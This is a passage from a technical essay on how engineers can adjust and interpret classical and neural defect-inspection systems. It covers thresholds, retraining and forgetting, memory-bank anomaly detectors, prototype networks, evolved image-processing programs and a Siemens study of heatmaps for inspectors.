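where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness in a window around the pixel, R is the largest standard deviation expected (normally 128), and k is a setting. If μ = 100, σ = 64 and k = 0.2, then T = 90, and the operator marks the pixel if it is darker than that. (A second mode marks light structures instead.) Raising k to 0.5 lowers T to 75, which suppresses clutter but loses fainter structures. The window has to be wider than the structures the engineer wants to find.

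Closing enlarges the marked regions and then shrinks them, which fills small holes, according to the OpenCV library's documentation. A larger circle fills larger holes. The value C appears to be an angle, and rotating a circle would have no effect, so even a readable pipeline can contain settings that do nothing.

Dilation enlarges the regions without shrinking them back. If A and B are the rectangle's width and height in pixels, each pass makes a region 3 pixels wider and 2 pixels taller, and 14 passes add 42 pixels to the width and 28 to the height. The result covers the crack with a wide margin, so it cannot be used to measure the crack's width. An engineer who needs the width can reduce the number of passes.

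When a classical pipeline misses a crack, an engineer can save the image after each step and look for the step where the crack disappears.

### Lowering a threshold

The local threshold mostly adjusts automatically to the lighting. If the brightness in the example above halves, μ falls to 50 and σ to 32, and T drops from 90 to 42.5. The adjustment is easier to follow with a fixed threshold.

Suppose a crack produces an edge response of 60 and the system marks everything above 40. If the lamp weakens and the response falls to 30, the system misses the crack. Lowering the threshold to 20 restores detection, but the system then also marks every other response between 20 and 40. Some of these come from edges that it marked before the lamp weakened. Others are new, because some sensor noise doesn't fade with the lamp. For example, the system now marks a noisy speck with a response of 25, which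 it previously ignored.

This change passes the identification test because the edge image shows a response of 30, below the threshold of 40. It also passes the prediction test because, before making it, the engineer can count the responses between 20 and 40 in recent images of good tiles.

The new threshold can only add marked pixels. Everything above 40 stays marked, and enlarging the input to closing or dilation never removes a marked pixel from the output. If the system rejects tiles with too much marked area, the new threshold can therefore cause false rejects but no additional missed defects.

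### The same problem in a trained network

A CNN trained on the same tiles might also miss the crack under the weaker lamp. Some of its early filters probably resemble the Sobel filter, but no label in the network marks which ones matter for cracks, and the evidence for a crack is usually spread over many filters.

Suppose the engineer does find a filter that responds to dark lines, and doubles its weights. If the next layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 values, 576 of its weights now receive doubled inputs. Some of them help detect cracks, while others may help recognise the printed pattern, the edge of the tile or a speck of dust. The edit affects all these tasks on every image, and the later layers combine the effects in ways that nobody can work out by hand.

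In practice, engineers retrain the network on images taken under the new lamp. Training adjusts many or all of the weights to reduce the average error, but it does not guarantee that earlier classifications will stay the same. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term negative flip for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. According to the paper, flips can affect even images that the old model classified with high confidence, for example when that model relied on a spurious correlation.

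Average accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts after an update. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) defines forgetting as the share of verdicts that an update changes from right to wrong, minus the share it changes from wrong to right. In its toy example, two updates have the same forgetting, but one changes one verdict in ten from right to wrong and the other changes three in ten. In a factory, those three verdicts might all involve the same kind of crack.

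It would help to know in advance which correct verdicts will become wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal warning sign for such errors in language models. Inspection networks are much smaller, so their errors might be easier to predict, but that would need separate evidence.

The best evidence on forgetting in inspection comes from Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*. They trained nine anomaly detectors on one product after another, using only images of good parts, and retested them on all the products so far after each update. On a set of three products, ordered from easy to hard, learning a later product lowered the AUROC on earlier ones by 0.289 on average, a large loss on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

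Measures against forgetting reduced the loss to 0.046. For most detectors, the measure was to mix stored images of old products into the training data. The average AUROC across all five single-dataset collections rose from 0.588 to 0.737, which is still far from what a factory would want. These figures average over strong and weak detectors, so a well-chosen detector should do better.

The order of the products also mattered. Even with the measures against forgetting, the average AUROC was 0.764 when the easy products came first and 0.708 when the hard ones did. In a classical pipeline, an engineer can set a threshold to 20 and a closing circle to 30 in either order and get the same pipeline.

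### What has to be checked again

Retraining can change any verdict, so the manufacturer has to revalidate the whole model, including on products and defects unrelated to the change. The useful comparison is between the old and new verdicts for each stored image.

To show with 95% confidence that the new model misses fewer than 1% of the defects the old one caught, the manufacturer must test it on 299 of those defects without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Many production lines don't have 299 defect examples in total, let alone 299 of each type.

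The decision threshold also needs checking. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) describes how to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but the guarantee holds only while the procedure that produces the scores stays fixed, so retraining voids it. According to the paper, 150 good images are too few to guarantee a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, so the manufacturer also needs a fair number of new good images.

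A careful manufacturer would also retest a classical pipeline after changing it, but the engineer who lowered the threshold knows to check the tiles with responses between 20 and 40.

### Why a heatmap doesn't supply the missing setting

Suppose the network rejects good tiles, and Grad-CAM highlights the printed pattern on them. Even if the map is faithful, it shows only which part of the image the network used as evidence. The engineer wants the network to give less weight to the pattern, but there is no setting for that.

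Grad-CAM computes a weight for each feature map in the last convolutional layer, so the engineer could find the map that contributed most to the rejection and turn it down like a setting. This might stop the false rejects but also cause missed defects on other tiles, because the map may respond to thin dark lines in general, including cracks. The heatmap of one tile doesn't show what the map responds to on other tiles.

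An engineer can also compute how the score would respond to a small change in each weight of the network, but these gradients point to nearly all the weights at once. Adjusting the weights along these gradients over many images amounts to training the network.

With the classical pipeline, the engineer could open the edge image, read the value 30 and compare it with 40, but a heatmap does not allow such a comparison.

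### Classical pipelines are harder to adjust than this suggests

The threshold example makes classical methods look easier to adjust than they are, because it changes one number in one step, whereas the steps of a real pipeline interact. If the lower threshold admits scattered specks, closing with a large circular structuring element may join them into a blob, and 14 passes of dilation will enlarge it. A later step that discards small regions would have removed the separate specks but keeps the blob, so an engineer who expected a few extra pixels gets a large false defect.

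The tile pipeline has only four steps, but Margraf and colleagues list 12 settings for them. Even three values per setting would give 531,441 combinations. *ReconfigISP* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with the pipelines inside cameras, which are modular but need laborious manual tuning whenever the sensor or the task changes.

Some changes to a classical pipeline also can't be made by adjusting its settings. If cracks and veins in a marble tile give the same edge response, no threshold separates them, and the engineer has to design a new processing step. A network might learn the difference from a few hundred examples. Many defects are like this, and a pipeline that can't detect them isn't useful just because it is easy to adjust.

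A classical pipeline is easier to adjust than a neural network, but only to a degree. The advantage is greatest in identifying which step to change, because each step has a known purpose. An engineer can predict how an edit will affect a single step, but less reliably how it will affect the whole chain. Whether the effect stays contained depends on the edit. When an edit goes wrong, the engineer can still trace the specks through the intermediate images to find out why.

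### What engineers can adjust in a deep inspection model

Networks aren't sealed boxes either. Engineers can adjust several things without retraining from scratch, and some of these come close to proper reconfiguration.

| What the engineer changes | Identification | Prediction | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Yes | Yes, from stored scores | In one direction |
| Written rules after the network | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside the rule's scope |
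| Reference images in a memory bank | Yes | Direction only | Mostly, with one bank per product |
| Prompt to a vision-language model | Yes | By trial | No guarantee |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | No | By trial | No guarantee |
| Selected weights, by model editing | Partly | By trial | No guarantee |

The simplest adjustment is to the decision threshold. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) recommends detectors that output a score instead of a label, so that users can trade missed defects against false rejects to suit the product. But the threshold applies to every input to the network, so an engineer can't lower it for dim cracks alone.

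In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), the standard threshold for the first stage would have flagged about 1% of good fabric. The researchers used a threshold 7.7 times lower, which caught all 20 defects but also flagged 49.3% of the good images. The paper acknowledges that they chose this threshold on the same images, so the detection rate may be lower on new fabric.

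Written rules applied to the network's output allow more selective adjustment. The ten rules at the Bosch station work this way, and an engineer could change the tolerated mark from 28 to 20 pixels without altering either network. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach for aircraft-engine parts, where a defect may be acceptable in one zone of a fan blade and not in another. The detector might have learned this from examples, but the team added explicit zone rules so that they would not have to trust that it had. However, rules act only on what the network reports, so they cannot recover the dim crack if the network doesn't detect it.

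#### Replaceable reference images

Engineers can adjust memory-based anomaly detectors without changing the neural network. PatchCore, the best known of these detectors, uses a fixed network to turn patches of good images into lists of numbers and stores a selection of these lists in a memory bank. The anomaly score of a new patch is the distance from its list to the nearest stored list. To teach the detector a new product, the engineer adds lists from good examples of that product to the bank.

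Ren, Köhle and colleagues (2025) tested this at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich in *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing*. Their test rig holds five workpieces in changing arrangements. They started with a memory bank built from 117 arrangements, then added one good image for each of 35 new ones.

| Memory bank | AUROC on the new arrangements |
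|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.535 |
| Simple update | 0.776 |
| Update that favours patches unlike those already stored | 0.890 |
| The same, with sharpened and blurred copies of each image | 0.992 |

A pass over the new data took about half a second on a small computer without using its graphics processor. That is very good for one image per variant, though the task is easier on this rig than in most factories because good images of the same arrangement are almost identical, unlike images of two good pieces of leather.

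The paper doesn't report how the updated detector performed on the original 117 arrangements, which the containment test requires. Adding a patch to the bank can never increase the distance to the nearest stored patch, so scores can only fall or stay the same. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a scratch on an old product is at a distance of 8 from the nearest patch in the bank. If a patch showing a new product's machined groove is added, and it is at a distance of 3 from the scratch, the scratch now scores 3 and passes as good. Adding reference images can therefore cause missed defects on old products but no new false rejects, the reverse of lowering an edge threshold.

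Keeping a separate bank for each product avoids most of this. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) reports that a version of PatchCore built this way forgets very little. However, the banks share a fixed amount of memory, so each new product shrinks the existing banks. With room for 12,000 patches, three products get 4,000 each, but four get only 3,000 each. This version also compares each image with every bank, so inspection slows down as products are added. A revised version first identifies the product and then searches only its bank. *MECAD* (2025) instead divides the memory among several "experts" and updates an expert only when it receives a new class of product. If the product is known in advance, the engineer could select the right bank directly.

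The engineer can also trace a verdict to the nearest stored patch and the image it came from. If someone has stored a defective part by mistake, deleting its patches fixes the problem. The engineer cannot do this with an ordinary classifier, because one training image's influence cannot be removed from the finished weights by hand.

All of this depends on the network staying fixed. Marcjan and colleagues also tested CFA, a detector that trains part of its network along with the bank. After every such update, the stored patches no longer match the network's output, so the software has to rebuild all the banks from the original images. The factory therefore has to keep those images and once again revalidate every product.

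#### Prompts, fine-tuning and model editing

A vision-language model takes instructions in words, so an engineer could write "ignore the printed logo", which is easy to find and edit. But the words pass through the same opaque weights as the image, so the engineer can learn what a new phrase does only by trying it on many parts. The phrase might also change verdicts on parts without a logo.

Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the already trained network, and it has the same drawbacks in a milder form. Some methods preserve the network's earlier decisions, but according to the paper on margin-preserving training, protecting the old classes can make the network worse at learning new ones.

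Model editing changes a few chosen weights to correct a particular output. Researchers developed it largely to correct facts in language models, and there is little evidence of how well it works in industrial inspection. Editing a filter that serves several patterns could, like doubling its weights, also change how the network handles the other patterns, so an edited network needs the same item-by-item comparison on old images as a retrained one.

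### Learned pipelines with separate stages

The difficulty may come more from training one large network to do everything than from learning itself. Cameras offer a way to test this, because they have traditionally processed images in stages such as noise removal, white balance and contrast, and many recent designs replace all these stages with a single network.

*Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns to processing images in stages. The main part of the system applies five steps in a fixed order: overall brightness, overall contrast, local contrast, colour, and a final brightness curve. For each photograph, a small network predicts the settings of each step, and the user can change them.

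The five steps are trained together on finished photographs, so their functions could easily have overlapped. The design limits this overlap. The brightness step can only multiply the whole image by one number, and the colour step can change colour but not brightness. The two contrast steps use the same kind of curve, so training includes penalties to limit one to overall contrast and the other to local detail.

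The result does well on the three tests. When Afifi and colleagues switched off local contrast, dark trees in a photograph stayed dark and the overall tone did not change. When they swapped in the colour step from another style, the colours changed but the trees stayed as dark as before. Neither change needed retraining. These examples are individual photographs, but on the full test set, removing each step also reduced quality in a way consistent with that step's role.

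Separate stages didn't necessarily make the pictures worse. Replacing the local contrast step with a less restricted network that had more parameters reduced the match to the target photographs from 27.49 to 25.35 decibels (higher is better). Adding a colour table raised the score on one artistic style from 25.31 to 26.56, but the team left it optional because it can interfere with the contrast steps. On a collection of photographs from many cameras, a single-block network with more than twice as many parameters did slightly better than the staged design.

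The fixed order of steps also matters. An earlier system by Yu and colleagues selects and arranges steps from a pool of 22 algorithms, with only 226 parameters to tune. Each step is readable, but the best sequence differs between datasets. Afifi and colleagues object that a step has no stable role when the order varies, because its effect depends on the steps before it.

Learned systems can therefore keep separately editable stages if the designers restrict what each stage can do. A user can override a setting the network picks for one photograph, such as brightness, but still can't read or edit how the network picks it.

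A camera's image-processing pipeline can be adjusted one stage at a time because engineers already knew what the stages should be. For example, a step that multiplies brightness by two can correct for a weak lamp, though it also amplifies noise. Inspection is harder to divide into stages because nobody has an equally clear list of steps for telling a crack from a vein in marble.

The later part of the job can be divided into steps. The aircraft inspectors Cabour and colleagues observed find a defect, identify its type, measure it, and compare it with the limits for that type and zone. A system could use networks to find and identify defects, and ordinary code to measure them and apply the limits. The engineer could then change a limit without retraining anything, but if a lamp hid the crack from the first network, the engineer would still need new images and a full revalidation.

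## The case for interpretable models instead of explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument against explaining black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes mainly about courts and hospitals, but the argument applies just as well to aircraft parts and structural welds:

1. A separate explanation cannot fully match the model it explains.
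2. People who make high-stakes decisions need the model's real reasons.
3. Interpretable models can often match black boxes in accuracy.
4. People should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions.

### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with a network on 90% of parts is wrong about the other 10%, and an inspector can't tell which parts those are.

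Even an explanation model that matches the original's every prediction can rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

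This argument fits methods like LIME, which imitate the network, better than it fits most heatmaps. An occlusion map records real drops in the network's score. The map isn't wrong, though it leaves out almost everything else about the network. Rudin separately objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. On one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

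Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that explanation models can be useful even though they are imperfect and work differently from the original model. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet it helps people understand gases, partly because physicists know when it stops working. Sullivan (2024) agrees in *SIDEs* that a simplification can be false and still be good, but applies an account of idealisation on which it may distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. The leading feature-importance methods fail this test.

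Grad-CAM seems to fail it too. It discards the evidence against a defect, even though that evidence can decide the classification, and nobody has established when its maps are reliable. Rudin's first premise is too strong as a general claim, but the concern behind it is justified for Grad-CAM, the method inspection studies use most.

### Whether users need the real reasons

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that machine learning developed around low-stakes uses such as online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even a single false negative may be unacceptable. Rudin adds that people often have to combine a model's output with facts the model lacks. The recidivism model COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. Similarly, an inspector who knows that someone dropped a turbine blade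 can't properly adjust a defect score of 0.3 without knowing what the model took into account.

One objection to requiring interpretable models is that a model's reliability matters more than whether people can understand its reasoning. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, draws on the philosophical view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can trace how it works. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar argument from medicine, that doctors should use whatever gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. If a network misses fewer cracks than an interpretable pipeline, choosing the pipeline could lead to deaths.

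That reply holds only if the manufacturer knows the miss rate. An estimate based on few defective examples is very uncertain, and a new lamp or supplier may change the rate. Readable rules are most useful in these cases, because an engineer can spot an absurd rule without any defective parts. But reading the rules doesn't reveal how many defects they miss, so an interpretable model also has to be tested on defective parts.

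Rudin also describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this. If so, finding some shortcuts doesn't require an interpretable model.

### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin's best evidence on accuracy comes from tabular data with meaningful features. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data.

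Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite data set usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it probably contains a model that people can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this argument and notes that developers can choose a model from the set instead of approximating a single black box.

Interpretability is harder to achieve with photographs. Unlike "three past offences", the brightness of a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short list of important pixels would not make a model readable. A large Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee that any model in it is readable. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and claims only that "some forms of interpretability" are possible there without losing accuracy. Fleisher thinks there does seem to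 be a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in visual recognition. According to *No silver bullet*, the term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition.

For inspection, it is therefore more useful to ask how much of a model's process, from photograph to verdict, a person can understand. In some candidate models, a person can understand only the last step, and in others nearly the whole process.

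### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To classify a bird, it might compare the head with a sparrow's head from the training set, do the same for the throat and feathers, and add up the weighted similarities for each species. These similarities determine the classification, so they explain it without a separate post-hoc method.

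Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography*, compared such a network directly with an ordinary one. They used X-ray scans of ceramic composites resembling aerospace parts, cut into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In both versions, a ResNet-50 converts each patch into 2,048 numbers. The ordinary version passes these to a normal final layer. The prototype version measures their distance from six stored prototypes, three for defects (pores, line-like defects and a mixture) and three for sound patches (air, healthy material and the boundary between them):

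share of prototype k = exp(−dₖ²/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/τ)

Here dₖ² is the scaled squared distance to prototype k, and τ controls how sharply the shares differ. The probability of a defect is the sum of the three defect shares. Suppose τ is 1 and the squared distances are 1, 3 and 4 for the defect prototypes and 2, 4 and 5 for the sound ones. The pore prototype then gets a share of 62%, and the probability of a defect is 73%.

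| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Prototype version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| F1 | 0.945 | 0.939 |
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.994 |

The test set contained about 418 patches, so the difference in accuracy is roughly one patch. The prototype version raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more defects, and in an aircraft part a missed defect is worse than a false alarm. All the patches came from four specimens that the manufacturer had deliberately made with many defects. About a third of the patches in the final dataset were defective, compared with 2.7% of those originally sampled, so neither network's score predicts its performance on production parts.

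The prototypes did not always match their labels. The first design had only two prototypes for defect-free patches, "air" and "healthy matrix", and during training both came to represent patches of even brightness. Defect-free patches containing an edge were grouped with the defects. The ResNet had arranged the patches more by contrast than by whether they were defective.

Peña Corredor and colleagues fixed this by adding the boundary prototype and penalising prototypes that moved away from examples chosen by an expert. They also made sure half of the expert's examples of each defect type contained an edge. They found the problem only because they examined the network's internal representation, and a user who saw just the label "healthy matrix" would have had no warning.

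Even with correct labels, an inspector can't tell from a 62% share for "pores" how the patch resembles a pore. The ResNet computes the 2,048 numbers in a way nobody can read. An engineer could vary the contrast of some pore patches and see whether the shares change, but engineers would have to run the same kind of test on an ordinary network.

### Concept bottlenecks and B-cos networks

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as two functions in sequence, ŷ = f(g(x)). The first, g, turns the image x into a list of named concepts, such as "scratch present" or "cap missing". The second, f, computes the verdict ŷ from that list alone. An inspector who sees that "scratch present" is wrong can correct it and recompute the verdict.

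The concept "scratch" is only as reliable as the labels and images used to train g. In this system a vision-language model labels the concepts in the training images, so g learns its mistakes too. If every scratched part in the training set also lay under the same lamp, g could learn to detect the lamp instead of the scratch. If g outputs fractions instead of yes or no, f might also learn to treat 0.61 and 0.64 differently, and the concept would then carry information beyond whether the part is scratched.

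B-cos networks have no named concepts. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, place them among networks whose output has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × xᵢ + constant

where the weight αᵢ of each input depends on the image. In an ordinary network, a unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit also multiplies that sum by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), which is small unless the input pattern points in the same direction as the weights. With B = 2, weights of length 1 and an input of length 10, the unit outputs 10 for a perfect match but only 2.5 at an angle of 60 degrees. Training therefore favours weights that look like the patterns they detect.

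For any one image, the layers of a B-cos network combine into a single set of weights, so the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the score. The resulting heatmap is part of the model's own calculation. But the weights change with every image, and the heatmap doesn't show how the network arrived at them. Like other heatmaps, it shows only location.

### Networks that find defects and rules that judge them

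Another option is to let a network find the defects and readable rules decide whether they matter. Müller, März and colleagues built such a system for metal castings in *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (2022). They first tried to locate the defects with methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, but the maps were not reliable enough, so they trained a network to outline defects directly. Ordinary software then measures each defect's size, roundness and distance from the centre, and sorts the values into categories such as "large" or "outer rim".

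A program called Aleph learns rules from these descriptions. A rule might reject any casting that has a large, elongated flaw on the outer rim. The inspector sees the rule in words and can accept the verdict but reject the reason. When the inspector does this for a rejected casting, the system adds an artificial "ok" example that satisfies the bad rule, which makes Aleph less likely to learn it again.

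Aleph learned three rules in less than ten seconds, with an accuracy of 98%. The result shows that the program can learn short rules quickly. It does not show that the rules would agree with a real inspector, because the team had labelled the 86 castings as "ok" or "defective" more or less arbitrarily.

The "size" label is also misleading. The system computes size by adding up the network's certainty over all the pixels of a flaw, and calls a total below 200 "small". A flaw of 500 pixels at a certainty of 0.35 scores 175 and counts as small, while one of 250 pixels at full certainty scores 250 and counts as medium. An inspector who reads "small flaw" would not guess that the flaw may be large and the network unsure about it.

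Fuzzy rules don't need a network if the pixels already have a meaning, as they do on a wafer map. An engineer might write that if the failed chips lie mostly near the rim and surround most of the wafer, the pattern is an edge ring. Each condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1. If the first holds to 0.8 and the second to 0.6, the rule usually gets the lower value, 0.6. The classifier then chooses the class with the highest value.

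A person can check every step of this. Wafer maps also resemble Rudin's tabular data more than photographs do, so the accuracy premise is more plausible for them. The rules would still have to compete with the 90.1% balanced accuracy of the CNNs in the wafer audit, and a scratch is harder to describe than a ring because it can run anywhere on the wafer.

### Programs that evolve

Genetic programming can make the whole route readable. The computer assembles a program from known image-processing steps, changes it at random, and keeps the changes that work best. The tile-crack pipeline described earlier came from such a search by Margraf and colleagues. They gave the computer 69 operators from the HALCON library and a grid with room for 70 steps. Rules prevented impossible combinations, such as a step that needs marked regions before any step has marked them. In each of up to 150 generations,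 the computer made four altered copies of the current best program and kept the best performer.

They scored the programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For segmentation, TP is the number of defect pixels that the program marks, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of good pixels it marks, and TN is the number it leaves unmarked. An MCC of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong. A high MCC is harder to achieve when defects are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 parts, the inspection system had a balanced accuracy of 94% but an MCC of only about 0.40, because most of its flags were false alarms.

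Margraf and colleagues tested the method on 36 industrial datasets with 6 to 105 training images each. These are some of the results, averaged over repeated runs:

| Dataset | Training images | Mean MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cable | 6 | 0.886 |
| Resin flow, window | 20 | 0.786 |
| Tile cracks | 8 | 0.643 |
| Wood scratches | 9 | 0.593 |
| Carpet | 10 | 0.303 |
| Steel sheets (Severstal) | 15 | 0.267 |
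| Fabric defects (AITEX) | 20 | 0.168 |
| Electrical commutators (KolektorSDD) | 8 | 0.094 |
| Carbon-fibre textile, lowest of several sets | 24 | 0.035 |

Only 8 of the 36 datasets had a mean score above 0.5, and 12 had a mean below 0.2. The scores measure how well each program fitted its training images, so the high ones may drop on new parts. The low scores are more informative, because a program that can't outline the defects in its own training images is unlikely to do better on new ones.

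Margraf and colleagues conclude that the method suits simple structures with clear contrast. The examples fit this conclusion, but their measures of image complexity correlated only weakly with the scores, at most 0.28. They did not compare the programs with a neural network because, they argue, the two differ too much in computation and hardware needs.

The scores also varied between runs on the same images. On carpet, the mean was 0.303 and the standard deviation was 0.154, so an engineer who repeats the search after the material changes may get a noticeably better or worse pipeline.

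#### Five steps for electron micrographs

Williams and Seltzman (2026), in *Optimization of Precipitate Segmentation Through Linear Genetic Programming of Image Processing*, used a simpler form in which the steps run in a single line. Their 21 electron micrographs show copper alloys for fusion reactors, and the program has to help outline precipitates, tiny particles that strengthen the metal. By hand, this can take more than an hour per image. The search could choose from 14 kinds of step, and the best program has five:

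1. Stretch the contrast of the whole image.
2. Even out the contrast within small areas.
3. Brighten the dark areas.
4. Sharpen the edges.
5. Replace each pixel with the median of a 5-by-7 neighbourhood to remove specks.

Fixed, hand-written code then draws the outlines. On held-out images, an average of 1.79% of pixels differed from a person's annotation, and the program took about two seconds per image. The program still merged neighbouring precipitates, missed small ones and sometimes marked streaks from the cutting process as particles.

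Williams and Seltzman call this near-human accuracy, but the percentage is hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the precipitates cover. If they cover 5%, a program that marks nothing has an error of only 5%. With that coverage and errors split evenly between missed and extra pixels, an error of 1.8% would mean that the program got about 30% wrong of the combined area of the precipitates and its own markings. They also picked the best of 27 trials using the same held-out images they used to measure the error, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. They did not test a neural network.

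The most encouraging comparison with deep learning comes from outside industry. Cortacero (2023) reports that evolved pipelines outlined biological structures about as well as leading deep-learning methods after training on far fewer images. Microscope images of cells may have more in common with images of precipitates than with images of scratches on brushed steel, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to inspection.

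#### Whether people can read the result

An engineer can read the five-step program in a minute and guess what would happen without the last step. The settings are harder to understand. The search chose a sharpening radius of 37.3409 because that value scored well, and nobody can say why it should not be 30.

Longer programs are a bigger problem. In *Improving Image Filters with Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Biau, Wilson and colleagues (2021) let the search insert and delete steps while evolving programs to find rocks in simulated lunar landscapes. The average MCC rose from 0.58 with the standard method to 0.70. But the standard programs used about seven active steps, while the new ones grew past the original limit of 50. Every step was still a documented operation, but 50 of them, with branches that split and rejoin, are hard to follow without a debugger. The trade-off between accuracy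 and readability therefore reappeared within a supposedly interpretable type of model.

A factory could limit this by capping the length, as Williams and Seltzman did. In their trials, a maximum of five steps gave lower errors than four or six, so a cap doesn't always reduce accuracy.

### Where the accuracy premise holds in inspection

| Task | Interpretable model | Evidence on the accuracy premise |
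|---|---|---|
| Classifying X-ray patches of ceramic composites | Prototype network | Supported by one direct comparison |
| Judging flaws in castings | Learned logical rules | Untested, because the labels were arbitrary |
| Outlining high-contrast defects, such as missing cables | Evolved programs | Promising training scores, but no network for comparison |
| Outlining precipitates in alloys | Evolved programs | Good agreement with a person, but no network for comparison |
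| Outlining faint defects in textiles or on commutators | Evolved programs | Probably contradicted, but without a direct comparison |

The commutator results come closest to a contradiction. The evolved programs scored 0.094 on their own training images, while the CNN that Dong and colleagues used missed only one defective item in its test set from the same collection. The programs had to outline the defect and the CNN only had to classify the whole image, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself.

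Rudin suggests two policies for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. For the X-ray patches, whether the ban applied would depend on how the regulator defined "equally well", because the prototype network matched the ordinary one in accuracy but missed slightly more defects. The milder policy would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. In inspection, that would mean running both models on the same unseen parts and publishing their missed defects and false rejects separately.

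## Experiments on whether heatmaps help inspectors

Experiments with people are needed to find out whether heatmaps improve inspection, because a heatmap's faithfulness to the network does not determine whether it helps. A heatmap that misrepresents the network can still help an inspector, for example by drawing attention to a real scratch, and a faithful one can do harm.

To isolate the effect of a heatmap, an experiment needs to give both groups the same AI verdict or score. If one group gets a verdict with a heatmap and the other gets no help, any improvement may come from the verdict. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps can improve people's performance, but that quite often they have no effect or even reduce it. Benefits were less common in tasks that focused on the image than in tasks that focused on the AI. This is discouraging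 for inspection, where the task is to judge the part in the image.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 56 participants were the available workforce of one shift, including quality engineers and team leaders, and knew the products and the inspection task well. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, or about 10 seconds per board. The boards were of four types, with 43 good and 7 defective examples of each. The defects included missing, wrong and faulty components.

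All workers saw each board next to a reference photograph of a faultless one. They also saw a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly good). The instructions explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. After exclusions, 22 workers had used the score alone and 26 had also used the heatmap.

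| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards rejected | about 5% | under 1% | 1.7% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

(The workers' false reject rates follow from the two rows above them.)

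The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the detection rate by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). The difference in speed was not significant. Senoner and colleagues also report a fivefold drop in the median error rate. The average error rate fell about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%.

### Where the gain came from

"AI alone" in the table means rejecting every board with a score below 90. Workers with heatmaps performed roughly as well as this rule. Workers who had only the score did much worse, and on average would have done better if they had applied the rule without looking at the boards.

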